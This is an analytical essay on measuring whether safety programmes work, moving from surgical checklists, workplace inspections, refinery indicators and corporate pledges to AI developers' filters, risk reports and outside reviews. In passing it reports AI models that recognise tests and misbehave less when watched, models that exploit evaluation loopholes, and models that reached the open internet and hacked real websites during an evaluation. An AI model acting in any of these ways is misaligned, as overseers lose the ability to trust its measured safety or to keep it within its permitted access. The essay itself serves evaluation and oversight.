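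This was another simple before-and-after study, so a stronger design can't explain why its result was different. The main differences were that it included almost every hospital in Ontario and that the hospitals were responding to a mandate. The results also show how chance can produce success stories. After adopting the checklist, three hospitals had significantly more complications and six had significantly fewer, and any of those six could have published an encouraging paper about its own results.

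Atul Gawande, a surgeon whose team helped to develop the checklist, replied that the study was too small and done too early. In *When checklists work and when they don’t*, he pointed out that a fifth of the operations were eye surgery, which hardly anyone dies from, and that the researchers looked at results only a few months after adoption. His main objection was that many teams probably weren't using the checklist. Ontario's hospitals reported their own compliance, and when British hospitals had done the same, observers found that staff followed the critical elements in 9% of cases.

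Gawande is partly right about the size of the study. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death runs from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, so the checklist may have saved a meaningful number of lives in Ontario. But the interval excludes anything close to the halving of deaths seen in the eight hospitals.

His point about use is harder to settle. Ninety-seven of the 101 hospitals had some special training or educational programme, but the ministry didn't require formal team training, and nobody observed what happened in the operating rooms. If Gawande is right, Ontario's hospitals didn't put the checklist into practice properly, and the results are weak evidence about how well it works when people use it. They are still the relevant results for a ministry deciding whether to mandate the checklist, since some hospitals will always tick the boxes and change nothing. A government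 that requires AI developers to publish safety frameworks faces the same problem, because some developers may publish one without changing what they do.

*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial in Norway with a stronger design. Five surgical specialties in two hospitals started using the checklist one after another, in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% of operations to 11.5% of those in which staff used the whole checklist. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but that could have been chance.

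In a 2019 debate, *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, the surgeons David Urbach and Justin Dimick objected that the trial wasn't blinded and that it left out patients whose teams hadn't complied. The second objection matters little, because complications still fell by 7.5 percentage points with those patients included, compared with 8.4 without them. The small number of specialties is a bigger concern. Orthopaedics accounted for 33% of operations before the checklist and 55% afterwards, so the two sets of patients weren't alike. The researchers adjusted for this and for the date, and the association remained strong.

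Haynes and Gawande, on the other side of the debate, cited two more comparisons, one of them from South Carolina. Deaths after inpatient surgery there fell by 22% at hospitals that completed a checklist programme with coaching and team training, but not at the state's other hospitals. Urbach and Dimick answered that deaths hadn't fallen measurably across the state, and that hospitals able to finish such a programme differ from the rest. Haynes and Gawande accepted that these studies may pick out hospitals with a capacity to improve, but argued that even motivated teams need tools.

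In Scotland, surgical deaths fell by 39% during a national safety programme that included a checklist, while deaths among patients who didn't have surgery showed no such change. This makes a general improvement in hospital care a less likely cause, but the comparison can't separate the checklist's effect from that of the rest of the programme.

There is fairly good evidence that the checklist reduces complications when teams use it, but weaker evidence that it prevents deaths. None of the later studies suggests that mandating the checklist would be enough to halve deaths.

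### California's random inspections

Government inspectors usually go to workplaces that have had accidents or complaints. Inspected workplaces therefore start with more injuries than others, so comparing the two groups makes inspections look less effective than they are. A before-and-after comparison has the opposite bias, because injury rates tend to fall after an unusually bad period even without an inspection. According to *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), studies that try to correct for such differences by matching or statistical adjustment can be highly inaccurate.

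California's safety regulator, however, chooses some of the workplaces it inspects at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%) and the cost of injuries by 26% (8.3% to 51.3%). There was no sign of harm to employment, sales or the firms' survival. The researchers measured injuries through workers' compensation claims, so the result didn't depend on what employers told the inspectors.

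ISHN's *Workplace safety inspections save lives, don't destroy jobs* called this study the first evaluation of a "clinical trial" of the state's inspections. The US Department of Labor, in a review that shares the study's title, classed it as nonexperimental and rated its causal evidence as moderate. The researchers didn't have the list from which the regulator had drawn the 409 workplaces, so they built their own comparison group, matched by industry and region, and calculated a difference-in-differences estimate. Inspectors also had some discretion to skip workplaces selected in the draw, and a few of these may have ended up in the comparison group.

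The reviewers were nonetheless fairly confident that inspections caused at least part of the drop in injuries, because the two groups had similar injury levels and trends beforehand. The interval is wide, so an inspection might prevent anywhere from one injury in 50 to one in six.

A later study of federal inspections avoided the problem with the list. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a sample of 13,251 workplaces that had been in the regulator's lottery between 2001 and 2010. The lottery records let researchers compare workplaces that were drawn with those that were not, whether or not an inspector ever arrived. Any organisation that assigns a programme at random should keep the full list of candidates, because keeping it takes almost no effort and reconstructing it later can be impossible.

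### What an AI developer could do

AI developers have an advantage over hospitals and factories because they can change a safeguard for some users without changing it for others. A company could randomly assign a new filter to half of its accounts and keep the current one for the rest.

Suppose each half contains a million accounts, and over a year users extract dangerous instructions 30 times with the old filter and 12 times with the new one. The estimated effect is 18 fewer extractions. If the extractions are independent, the standard error of the difference is about √(30 + 12) = 6.5, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 31. The new filter almost certainly helped, but it might have prevented five extractions or thirty. (These figures are invented. If the harm is so rare that neither half records a case, random assignment can't help.)

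The company should assign each account to one filter, because a user whose messages alternated between the two could get a blocked request through by repeating it. Even then, determined attackers may open several accounts and use the ones with the weaker filter. This would shift attacks from the new filter's group to the control group, so the comparison would exaggerate the new filter's effect.

If the company counts only the misuse that each filter catches, the half with the better filter will appear to have more misuse. The company therefore has to count misuse by a separate method, such as human review of a random sample of conversations from both halves.

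Leaving half the users without a safeguard would be hard to defend if the harm were a biological weapon. Comparing a new safeguard with an existing one is easier to justify, provided nobody yet knows which is better. For the most serious risks, the company can randomise testers instead of users. It could hire 40 people to attack a closed system, randomly assign each to a version with or without the safeguard, and count how many succeed in each group. This measures how well the safeguard resists paid attackers, which may differ from how much it reduces real misuse.

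Staggered introduction suits safeguards on a company's own staff and agents. A developer with eight research teams could introduce a system that blocks unauthorised actions by agents to one team every two weeks, in random order. If the same system also detects such actions, recorded incidents will jump in each team when the system is introduced. The company can avoid this by running detection silently in all eight teams from the beginning and staggering only the blocking. A developer that introduces a safeguard everywhere at once after an incident, as OpenAI did with some of its monitoring, may be acting sensibly, but it can no longer compare teams that have the safeguard with teams that don't yet have it.

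Comparing one generation of models with the next is easier but more often misleading, because companies usually release a new model with new safeguards. Suppose 300 of 1,000 test attacks succeed against the old model with its old filter, and 120 succeed against the new model with its new filter. The company can separate the effects of the two changes by also testing the new model with the old filter. If 200 attacks succeed in that test, the new model accounts for 100 of the 180 prevented attacks and the new filter for 80. The company also needs new attacks, because developers may have trained the newer model to resist the old ones. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it would in real use.

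Anthropic ran a controlled comparison between its automated red-teaming system and its bug bounty, and the system won almost every time. Luck is a poor explanation, because if the two methods were equally good, one chosen in advance would win all eight questions only once in 256 tries, even if an assessor counts the three related classifiers as one.

But the human attackers weren't a random sample, and they worked under different conditions from the automated system. An outsider would also want to know whether the system's builders had seen the bounty submissions, because a system that learned from those submissions couldn't replace them. The comparison measures how well Anthropic finds weaknesses. To estimate the effect on safety, the company would have to fix what each method found and then measure how often new attackers succeed.

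Developers that run training programmes can use rejected applicants as a control group. For example, a developer that scores every applicant to a fellowship for safety researchers can compare the lowest-scoring people it admitted with the highest-scoring people it rejected. A difference of a point or two near the cut-off is mostly chance, so if both groups are equally likely to be working on safety eighteen months later, the fellowship probably made little difference to their careers. One cohort will rarely have enough people near the cut-off for a reliable comparison, so several companies might have to pool their results.

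### Aims with no possible control group

Some aims have no comparison group because they concern something that exists only once. Anthropic wants its policy proposals to influence how governments manage AI, but there is only one US federal government, and it might have passed the same law without them. A company has only one board, so it can't run old and new governance structures side by side. It may also have only one flagship model whose weights a thief would want, and it can't leave a second copy poorly guarded for comparison. There is also no comparison group for the aim of avoiding a global catastrophe.

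An assessor can still test parts of these aims. Hired intruders can try to steal a decoy file from systems with and without a new security control. Researchers can apply an alignment method to some small models and not to others, although the result may not hold for much larger models. For a policy aim, the assessor can check whether the steps the programme relied on happened, for example whether legislators met the company, changed a draft afterwards and used the company's wording.

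It also helps to have people with no stake in a programme write down, before it starts, what they think would happen without it. For example, they could estimate the chance that a given law would pass within two years. If they put that chance at 80% and the law passes, the company can claim little of the credit. Their forecasts can be wrong, but they can't be influenced by the outcome, as an estimate the company makes afterwards can.

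## Measuring protection against rare disasters

A developer that has never caused a catastrophe may have good safeguards or may have been lucky. As far as anyone knows, nobody has started a pandemic with the help of an AI model, so an assessor has no cases to compare before and after a programme. A clean record still provides some information, which a short calculation can quantify.

### What a clean record can show

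Suppose that a developer has the same probability p of causing a disaster every year, and that one year's outcome doesn't affect the next. The probability of getting through n years without a disaster is then (1 − p)^n. If p were high, a long clean record would take implausible luck. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that gives the observed record less than a 5% chance. The highest value they can't reject, called the 95% upper bound, solves this equation:

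(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, a developer would need about 3 ÷ 0.01 = 300 years without a disaster to show that the yearly risk is below 1%. An assessor can add up the years of several developers, but twelve developers would still need 25 years each without a disaster.

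AI developers' records are far too short to show whether their safety programmes prevent rare disasters. If all twelve companies with published safety frameworks had been running them for three years, which most haven't, they would have 36 developer-years between them. If no disaster had occurred in that time, the 95% upper bound on the risk would be about 8% per developer per year. That outcome would also be likely whether or not the programmes worked. With a risk of 1% a year, 36 developer-years would pass without a disaster 70% of the time. If the programmes had cut the risk to 0.1%, the figure would be 96%.

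The true risk could be far below the upper bound, but the record alone can't show that. A single disaster raises the 3 in the formula to 4.7 and the 300 years to about 470.

The assumptions that developers' records are independent and that the risk is constant are both doubtful for AI. Developers use similar methods and face the same attackers, so twelve clean records in one year are weaker evidence of safety than twelve independent ones would be. The risk isn't constant because a model released this year may be able to do things that no earlier model could, and years of running weaker models provide little evidence about its risk.

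The rule is more useful for events that a company can observe thousands of times. If 3,000 independent attacks on a filter all fail, the success rate is probably below 0.1% per attack. But if real users make 100,000 such attacks a year, a rate below 0.1% still allows up to 100 successes. And 3,000 rewordings of the same attack are much weaker evidence than 3,000 different attacks.

After a safeguard failure, Anthropic searched the affected conversations for misuse, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. One of its models flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from contractors' red-teaming exercises. Staff read the other 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. By the rule of three, up to about 10% of the red-teaming transcripts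 could still contain some. This matters because Anthropic acknowledged that, before April 2026, an attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors.

Another approach is to break the disaster into steps and estimate each one. Suppose ten people a year try to make a biological weapon with a model's help, 5% of them get past the company's filter, and 2% of those succeed in making the weapon. The expected number of weapons is 10 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.01 a year, or one a century. A filter that let only 1% through would reduce that to one in 500 years. The company can test its filter, but the other two figures are largely guesses. People skilled enough to beat the filter may also be more capable in the laboratory, in which case multiplying the figures underestimates the risk.

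### How many incidents a comparison needs

Less serious incidents happen more often, so an assessor can compare how many occur in equal periods before and after a programme begins. Suppose a company has four incidents a year and the programme halves that to two. Any given incident would then have a two-thirds chance of falling in the earlier period, compared with one-half if the programme had no effect. The assessor needs enough incidents to tell these two probabilities apart.

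Analysts commonly ask for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if it isn't. The total number of incidents they need is

N = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(2/3 × 1/3)) ÷ (2/3 − 1/2)]² ≈ 68

Here 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-curve values for the 5% level and 80% power. They multiply the standard deviations of one toss of the fair coin and one toss of the biased coin, respectively. One year before the programme and one year after it yield six incidents in total, so collecting 68 takes about 11 years before the programme and 11 years after it.

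Few assessors can wait that long. If an assessor compares the year before a programme began with the year after, and six incidents occurred across the two years, the improvement is statistically significant only if all six occurred in the first year. A programme that halves the incident rate would produce that result only about 9% of the time. An assessor who finds "no significant change" over such a short period has therefore learned almost nothing about whether the programme works.

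Larger effects are much easier to detect. If the programme cut incidents by 90%, about nine incidents would be enough to detect the change, which would take roughly two years of data from before the programme and two years from after. Ten similar companies that pooled their counts could detect a 50% cut with just over a year of data from each period, although they would still have to rule out other causes of the fall.

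An AI developer will replace its models many times in 11 years. Bengio and colleagues describe the resulting "evidence dilemma" for governments, which can entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

### When reporting changes

Incident counts also depend on how many incidents people notice and report. Suppose the true number falls from 100 to 70 a year while the share reported rises from 30% to 60%. Incidents have fallen by 30%, but reports have risen from 30 to 42, so anyone who sees only the reports will think incidents have risen by 40%. Safety programmes often produce this pattern because they install monitoring and encourage staff to speak up.

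The opposite error, taking a low incident count as evidence of safety, is more dangerous. If a company ties managers' bonuses to a low count, they may report half as many incidents without preventing any. A count can also stay at zero because nobody is looking for incidents. thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times during an evaluation, and hacked real websites three times. The company didn't notice until events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old records.

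A company can estimate how many incidents it misses by planting simulated ones. For example, its staff and systems might catch 30 of 100 planted incidents last year and 60 of 100 this year, and report 30 real incidents last year and 42 this year. Dividing the real reports by the share of planted incidents caught gives an estimated total of 100 real incidents last year (30 ÷ 0.3) and 70 this year (42 ÷ 0.6). This works only if the planted incidents are as hard to spot as real ones.

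Another check is to compare the results of two separate detection methods. Suppose automated monitoring finds 40 incidents and human review finds 30, including 20 that the monitoring also found. The monitoring caught two-thirds of the incidents the reviewers found, so the true total is probably about 40 ÷ (2/3) = 60. This estimate will be too low if both methods tend to miss the same subtle cases.

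### Leading and lagging indicators

Because harm is rare and counts are unreliable, safety managers also measure precautions. *A study of leading indicators for occupational health and safety management systems* (Almost, VanDenKerkhof and colleagues, 2018) defines a lagging indicator as a measure taken after events, such as an accident rate or compensation costs, and a leading indicator as a condition or measure that precedes an event. For an AI developer, confirmed misuse is a lagging indicator, and the share of models tested before release is a leading one.

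Leading indicators produce data every week, so evaluators don't have to wait 11 years for results. But they are useful only if improving them reduces harm, and the evidence that it does is fairly weak. Almost and colleagues cite research that links elements of safety management systems to low injury rates, but also a systematic review that found a lack of rigorous research on whether introducing such systems improves workers' health and safety. A well-run company may have both more training and fewer injuries without the training causing the lower injury rate.

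Almost and colleagues planned to test six leading indicators, including senior management's commitment and employees' involvement, in two Ontario hospitals over a year. Their outcome measures included injury claims, hours of training and the number of managers trained. A hospital could improve on several of these without preventing any injuries.

Tracking only whether staff follow safety steps can also miss an improvement in outcomes. At one hospital that adopted the surgical checklist, complications fell even though staff followed the six safety steps no more often than before.

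A company can check a leading indicator by seeing whether the teams or products that improve on it go on to suffer less harm than the others. If harm is too rare for that, the company can test a step between the indicator and the harm. For example, a developer that tracks how quickly it fixes reported jailbreaks could find out whether faster fixes make hired attackers less successful.

### The Texas City refinery

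Some indicators measure the wrong danger. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 180. Operators restarting a processing unit had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while an instrument showed the level falling. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and its vapour caught fire.

BP's Texas City refinery had a low personal-injury rate. In its final investigation report (2007), the US Chemical Safety Board concluded that BP's reliance on this rate had failed to give a true picture of process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases. The same year, an independent panel chaired by the former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates at its US refineries for a sign of acceptable process safety, which gave the company "a false sense of confidence".

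A refinery can reduce falls and cuts with better ladders and gloves, but these don't stop a tower from overflowing. Falls and cuts are also much more common than explosions, so they make up most of any combined injury count.

BP had better leading indicators but failed to act on them. According to the Chemical Safety Board, most of the tower's startups in the previous five years had involved abnormally high pressures or liquid levels, and BP hadn't investigated them as near misses. Audits and surveys had also found serious safety problems at the site, but managers did too little about them.

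The Board recommended an industry standard for process safety indicators, and the American Petroleum Institute published one in 2010. It has four tiers, from serious releases down to everyday discipline. An AI developer could build something similar, as in the right-hand column of this table:

| Tier | At a refinery | A possible equivalent for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Major release of hazardous material | A user gets substantial help with a weapon |
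| 2 | Smaller release | A user gets dangerous but incomplete instructions |
| 3 | A safety system has to act, for example a relief valve opens | An attack passes the first filter and a later check stops it |
| 4 | Overdue inspections or training | A model released before its tests are finished |

Events in the third tier are especially informative because they come close to harm but happen more often than harm itself. A company still has to interpret them carefully, because a rise in attacks stopped at the last check could mean that the first filter is getting worse, that more people are attacking, or that the last check has improved.

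Any of these measures can lose its value once people are rewarded for improving it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The Chemical Safety Board found a "check the box" mentality at Texas City, where staff signed off on safety requirements they hadn't met. If an AI company paid bonuses for the share of models tested before release, staff could raise the share by shortening the tests or by reclassifying new models as minor updates that don't need testing.

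thezvi has a similar worry about Anthropic's alignment tests, since a company that knows what it will measure is likely to manage that measure. He notes that Claude's own review of the August 2026 Risk Report, which Anthropic included in the document, raised the concern too. One remedy is to keep some tests away from the people who train the model and use them only for the final assessment.

### Models that recognise tests

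AI models can behave differently when they recognise a test. Suppose a model never misbehaves in tests it recognises but misbehaves in 5% of all other cases. If it recognises half of the tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 2.5%. If further training teaches it to recognise 90% of them, the measured rate falls to 0.5%. The developer would report an 80% improvement, although the model would still misbehave in 5% of the real situations that it didn't mistake for tests.

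Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* with OpenAI in September 2025. The researchers trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as lying or withholding relevant information. They then tested the models in a wide range of situations that differed from the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

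However, the trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that the situation might be a test. The models took fewer covert actions when the researchers added such remarks to the reasoning, and more when the researchers removed them. Test awareness may therefore explain some of the improvement, but the researchers couldn't say how much. The training may well have worked, but the thirtyfold reduction isn't a reliable estimate of how much the training would change behaviour in real use.

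Both models are old, but the problem has grown since. Bengio and colleagues report that models have also become more likely to exploit loopholes in evaluations, which can make a score misleading even when a model doesn't change its behaviour for a test. Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real tasks, and can compare the results with what monitoring finds after release. If a model misbehaves in 0.4% of tests but in 3% of comparable real cases, the tests are missing most of the misbehaviour.

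### Benchmarks that track capability, and thresholds that move

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety examined whether safety benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models on safety, measure anything different from general ability. They gave each of several dozen models an overall capability score, based on common tests of knowledge and reasoning, and checked how closely those scores correlated with the models' safety scores. On many safety benchmarks, more capable models did better. A company could therefore report progress on safety by making a larger model, without doing any safety work.

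The models in the study are now several generations old, and some safety benchmarks did not have this fault. In 2025, Ren and other colleagues followed the study with MASK, a benchmark that measures honesty separately from accuracy by checking whether a model under pressure contradicts the answers it otherwise gives. They found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

An assessor can estimate a single programme's effect by comparing its model with others of similar capability. Suppose a safety score rises from 60 to 82 between two models, and other models as capable as the new one typically score 80. Capability alone would account for 20 of the 22 points, leaving two that the programme might have added.

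Tests also stop being informative as models improve. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development. On one suite of research tasks, a score below 0.6 would have helped to show that the model wasn't equivalent to an entry-level researcher, but it scored 0.613. On another suite, it reached or nearly reached the maximum score on most tasks. Anthropic still rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as very low, relying heavily on its own staff's opinions of the model. That month, Anthropic acknowledged on its policy page that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

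The problem was worse by August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as less confident about an internal model than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. The size of the improvement varied across other measures. According to thezvi, the new model was only 1.5 points ahead on a general capability index, which he equates to about a month of progress. But on a measure of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, while the earlier Mythos 5 scored 50.3%.

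Thresholds can change too. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to match the threat it was most concerned about. thezvi considers the new version a reasonable main scenario but worries that it covers only models that can replace scarce human experts and leaves out other routes to a weapon. When a threshold changes between two reports, the same verdict in both doesn't mean the risk has stayed the same. To compare them, an assessor can apply the old threshold to the new model as well.

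### Self-assessment and outside review

When tests are no longer conclusive, much depends on who interprets the remaining evidence. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's February report. Anthropic gave METR an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring the pace of AI progress, the questions from a staff survey and summaries of the follow-up conversations. METR also used material from a previous review, including Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

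The main evidence was a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies several faults in the survey. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so a person who thought the chance was 1% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was 49%. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for ruling out a higher risk level, which may have encouraged low answers.

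Five of the 16 originally gave a different answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. Four of them then said the chance was below 50%. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but following up only the worrying answers can correct errors in only one direction. METR also doubted that staff could judge such questions accurately. In a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower.

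The fifth person never answered the question directly. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a "no". METR learned this from Anthropic's correspondence, so an outsider with only the public report couldn't have caught the mistake. The correct result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing. Even if those 15 people were a random sample, by the rule of three up to about a fifth of similar staff could disagree with them.

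METR's broader objection to Anthropic's argument was that ruling out full automation of research wasn't enough to rule out the danger. A model that carried out all the experiments while people chose the research direction could still speed up AI progress dramatically.

METR agreed that the risk from this model was very low, but concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish this. METR based its own judgement largely on evidence from outside the report, including its own evaluations and the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any risky field of science. Comparing only the two verdicts would miss the problem that the review found in Anthropic's evidence.

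An earlier outside review of a different document about the same model was less critical. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly.

METR wasn't fully independent in the later review either. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it didn't, and it removed no text. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions of sensitive information. It recommended larger surveys with neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1%. It also suggested leading indicators of AI progress, such as research spending and algorithmic efficiency.

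METR published its review in May 2026, along with a second version written on the assumption that Anthropic would correct the survey result and add the word "modest" to its description of the question. Anthropic's policy log, updated on 26 May, contains no reply to the wider criticisms. According to thezvi, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust also did not use its new power to request an outside review of the August report. He thinks it should request one next time.

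## How often organisational change and corporate pledges succeed

Nobody has produced good evidence that 70% of organisational change initiatives fail, though consultants often say so. The figure began as a guess. If it were right, an assessor who knew nothing else about a new safety programme could start by assuming a 30% chance that it would succeed, since most such programmes require people to change how they work.

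### Where the 70% came from

In their 1993 book on reengineering, the radical redesign of a company's processes, Michael Hammer and James Champy gave an "unscientific estimate" that 50% to 70% of organisations that tried it didn't achieve the dramatic results they intended (quoted in Entrepreneur's *Debunked*). A company could miss "dramatic" results and still improve considerably. Hammer distanced himself from the number in 1995, writing that reengineering has "no inherent success or failure rate", according to StrategyU's *Do 70% of change initiatives really fail?*, a former consultant's history of the claim.

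In 2000, Michael Beer and Nitin Nohria called it a "brutal fact" in *Harvard Business Review* that about 70% of all change initiatives fail. They cited no evidence, so it isn't clear whether they took the number from Hammer and Champy, whose estimate covered only one management method.

Consultancies then repeated this failure rate. StrategyU traces the figure in a 2008 Bain article to a 2002 article that relied on Beer and Nohria. A 2021 McKinsey report cites John Kotter, a writer on organisational change, who estimated the rate at over 70%. Kotter included changes that organisations needed but never launched, so even if his number were accurate, it wouldn't be a failure rate for existing programmes.

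Hughes (2011), in *Do 70 per cent of all organizational change initiatives really fail?*, examined five published versions of the 70 per cent claim and found no valid and reliable evidence for any of them. Academics kept making the claim, and some cited him in support of it. Hughes (2022), in *Reflections*, reports that the editors of a journal's special issue referred to his paper when they wrote that most change initiatives fail in some way, and that the journal refused to print a correction.

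In *We found the real reason 70% of transformations fail*, Dhar, Ellmer and Jameson (2026) still put the failure rate at around 70% and added that it hadn't improved in decades. All three work for BCG, a consultancy that helps companies carry out such changes. Similar figures circulate about Lean, a method for removing waste from work. Lean Blog's *Do 90% of Lean Transformations Really Fail?* (2026) describes how repetition can make a claim with one origin look as if it has many.

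Hughes showed that the claim that 70% of organisational changes fail lacks evidence, but he didn't show that it is false. The true rate could be 70%, or much higher or lower, so rejecting the figure gives an assessor no grounds for assuming that most changes succeed.

Hughes also doubts that organisational change has a general failure rate. People disagree about whether a change worked, and the answer can depend on when they look. StrategyU gives two of his examples. In a study of restructuring at 11 American hospitals, employees sometimes believed that costs and quality had got worse when both had improved. In 1984, *BusinessWeek* judged that a third of the companies praised in a famous management book two years earlier had failed, but by 2002 the companies in the book had easily outperformed the stock market.

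These are good reasons not to use one success rate for every kind of change, but they don't rule out a rate for a narrow class of aims with a fixed definition of success and a fixed date.

### What managers report

Surveys by consultancies at least draw on the experience of people who have been through a change. McKinsey's *Losing from day one* reports that less than a third of respondents thought their company's transformation had both improved performance and sustained the improvement. In McKinsey's earlier surveys, 26% of respondents in 2015 and 20% in 2012 called a transformation very or completely successful on both counts. McKinsey's *How to implement transformations for long-term impact* applies a stricter standard, and only one respondent in eight said their company was managing a top-performing transformation and following it through.

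Jones, Firth and colleagues (2019), in *Factors Contributing to Organizational Change Success or Failure*, found almost the reverse. They analysed 200 essays by managers and human resources professionals on postgraduate courses at a British business school, each describing a change the writer had led, supported or been subject to. The writers considered 145 of the changes (72.5%) successful.

The writers were given no definition of "successful", and one of them used the word for a change that had damaged employees' trust and left them dissatisfied. The writers also chose which change to write about, and the researchers kept only essays that had passed with a mark of at least 50%.

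The two results could even describe the same set of changes. Suppose 100 managers each rate one change, and 10 call it completely successful, 20 very successful, 42 fairly successful and 28 unsuccessful. A survey that counts only the top two answers will report a success rate of 30%, while one that asks for a yes or no will probably report about 72%. (These figures are invented.)

StrategyU lists survey results that put the success rate of organisational change anywhere from 12% to 88%. Bain's 12% counts only companies that fully achieved their original ambition. Prosci's 88% covers only projects with excellent change management. People who think a project went well are likely to say that its managers did an excellent job, so the 88% may partly reflect hindsight.

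McKinsey's 2015 survey has a similar problem. It found a success rate of 79%, three times the average, among organisations that had taken a rigorous approach and finished all their initiatives. But that figure excludes every transformation that a company abandoned halfway, and respondents may remember a successful change as more rigorous than it was.

Reported success rates also depend on who is asked. In another McKinsey survey, line managers and frontline employees were the least likely to say that a transformation had succeeded. An AI developer that asked only its executives about a safety programme would probably hear a more favourable account than one that asked the engineers who follow the new procedures.

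A survey of managers is a poor substitute for a count of outcomes. A count, like the scoring of Anthropic's roadmap, starts with a list of dated aims, whereas a survey starts with people, so it can include one large transformation many times and miss a forgotten one. Respondents also usually decide what the aim was after they know the result. Even when McKinsey asks whether performance improved, the answers don't measure the transformation's effect on performance.

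### Climate targets that ended in 2020

It is easier to count how many corporate climate targets are met, because they have numbers and deadlines. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, *Nature Climate Change*, 2025) followed 1,041 firms with targets to reduce their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. The data came from CDP, which collects companies' climate disclosures.

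The researchers kept only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least about 80% of the firm's direct emissions (Scope 1) or of its emissions from purchased energy such as electricity (Scope 2). On average, these targets required a 24% cut.

The researchers counted 633 firms that achieved their targets, 88 that failed and 320 whose targets disappeared. A target counted as disappeared if the firm hadn't already achieved it and stopped reporting on it before the final results were due. These targets would be classed as withdrawn in the terms used for AI developers' aims.

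The success rate depends mainly on what an assessor does with those 320 firms:

- If they count as not achieved, the rate is 633 out of 1,041, or 61%.
- If the assessor leaves them out, the rate is 633 out of 721, or 88%.

The second figure is hard to defend because the missing firms weren't a random sample. They had been more likely than the successful firms to fall behind in earlier years. Jiang and colleagues looked at the emissions data of the missing firms with absolute targets, which limit a firm's total emissions, and found that 63% would have missed their targets.

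If the same share applied to all 320 firms, about 118 would have reached their targets without reporting it. That would bring the total to 751 out of 1,041, or 72%. This is probably the best estimate of how often firms cut their emissions by as much as they promised. The 61% is a better measure of delivery, since a firm that stops reporting on a target hasn't shown that it kept its promise. Some firms, though, replaced a 2020 target with a more ambitious one for a later year, and an assessor could reasonably list those separately.

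Leaving out the withdrawn targets can also hide differences between industries. In the energy sector, 15 firms achieved their targets, two failed and 11 had targets that disappeared. Among the 17 firms with a known outcome, 88% succeeded, the same rate as in the whole sample. Among all 28 firms, 54% succeeded, one of the lowest rates of any industry.

Even the 61% may be too high. Jiang and colleagues counted all 633 firms as successes based on the firms' own reports. These firms had cut their emissions by more than the firms that failed, which supports the general pattern but doesn't verify each claim. A firm with several targets also counted as a success if it met one and let another disappear, provided it didn't report a failure.

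The sample also excludes firms that stopped reporting to CDP altogether. The researchers think most of these left because of unrelated business events, but some may have had targets they were going to miss. If there were 100 such firms, the success rate would fall from 61% to 55%. (The 100 is invented.)

None of these figures measures the effect of the pledges themselves. A firm could reach its target because the electricity grid became cleaner or because it sold a factory. The pandemic also cut production in many industries in 2020, which may have helped some firms meet targets they would otherwise have missed. Only 15% of the disappearances happened that year, so the pandemic doesn't explain most of them.

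### What happened to the firms that missed

Most of the 88 firms that missed their targets faced few consequences. News media covered only three of the failures. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the firms, and only 26 of these acknowledged the miss. They detected no significant reaction in share prices, no general fall in environmental ratings and no increase in shareholder proposals about the environment. Announcing the targets, however, had brought firms better media sentiment and higher environmental scores.

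The three failures that reached the news were at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, and each company had admitted its failure in its own reports. In the days around the coverage, Kraft Heinz's shares did about 5.8% worse than expected and FedEx's about 4.2% worse. Both companies received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two cases are too few to show that the coverage caused any of this, but the researchers worry that the public may punish firms that admit a failure more than firms that keep quiet.

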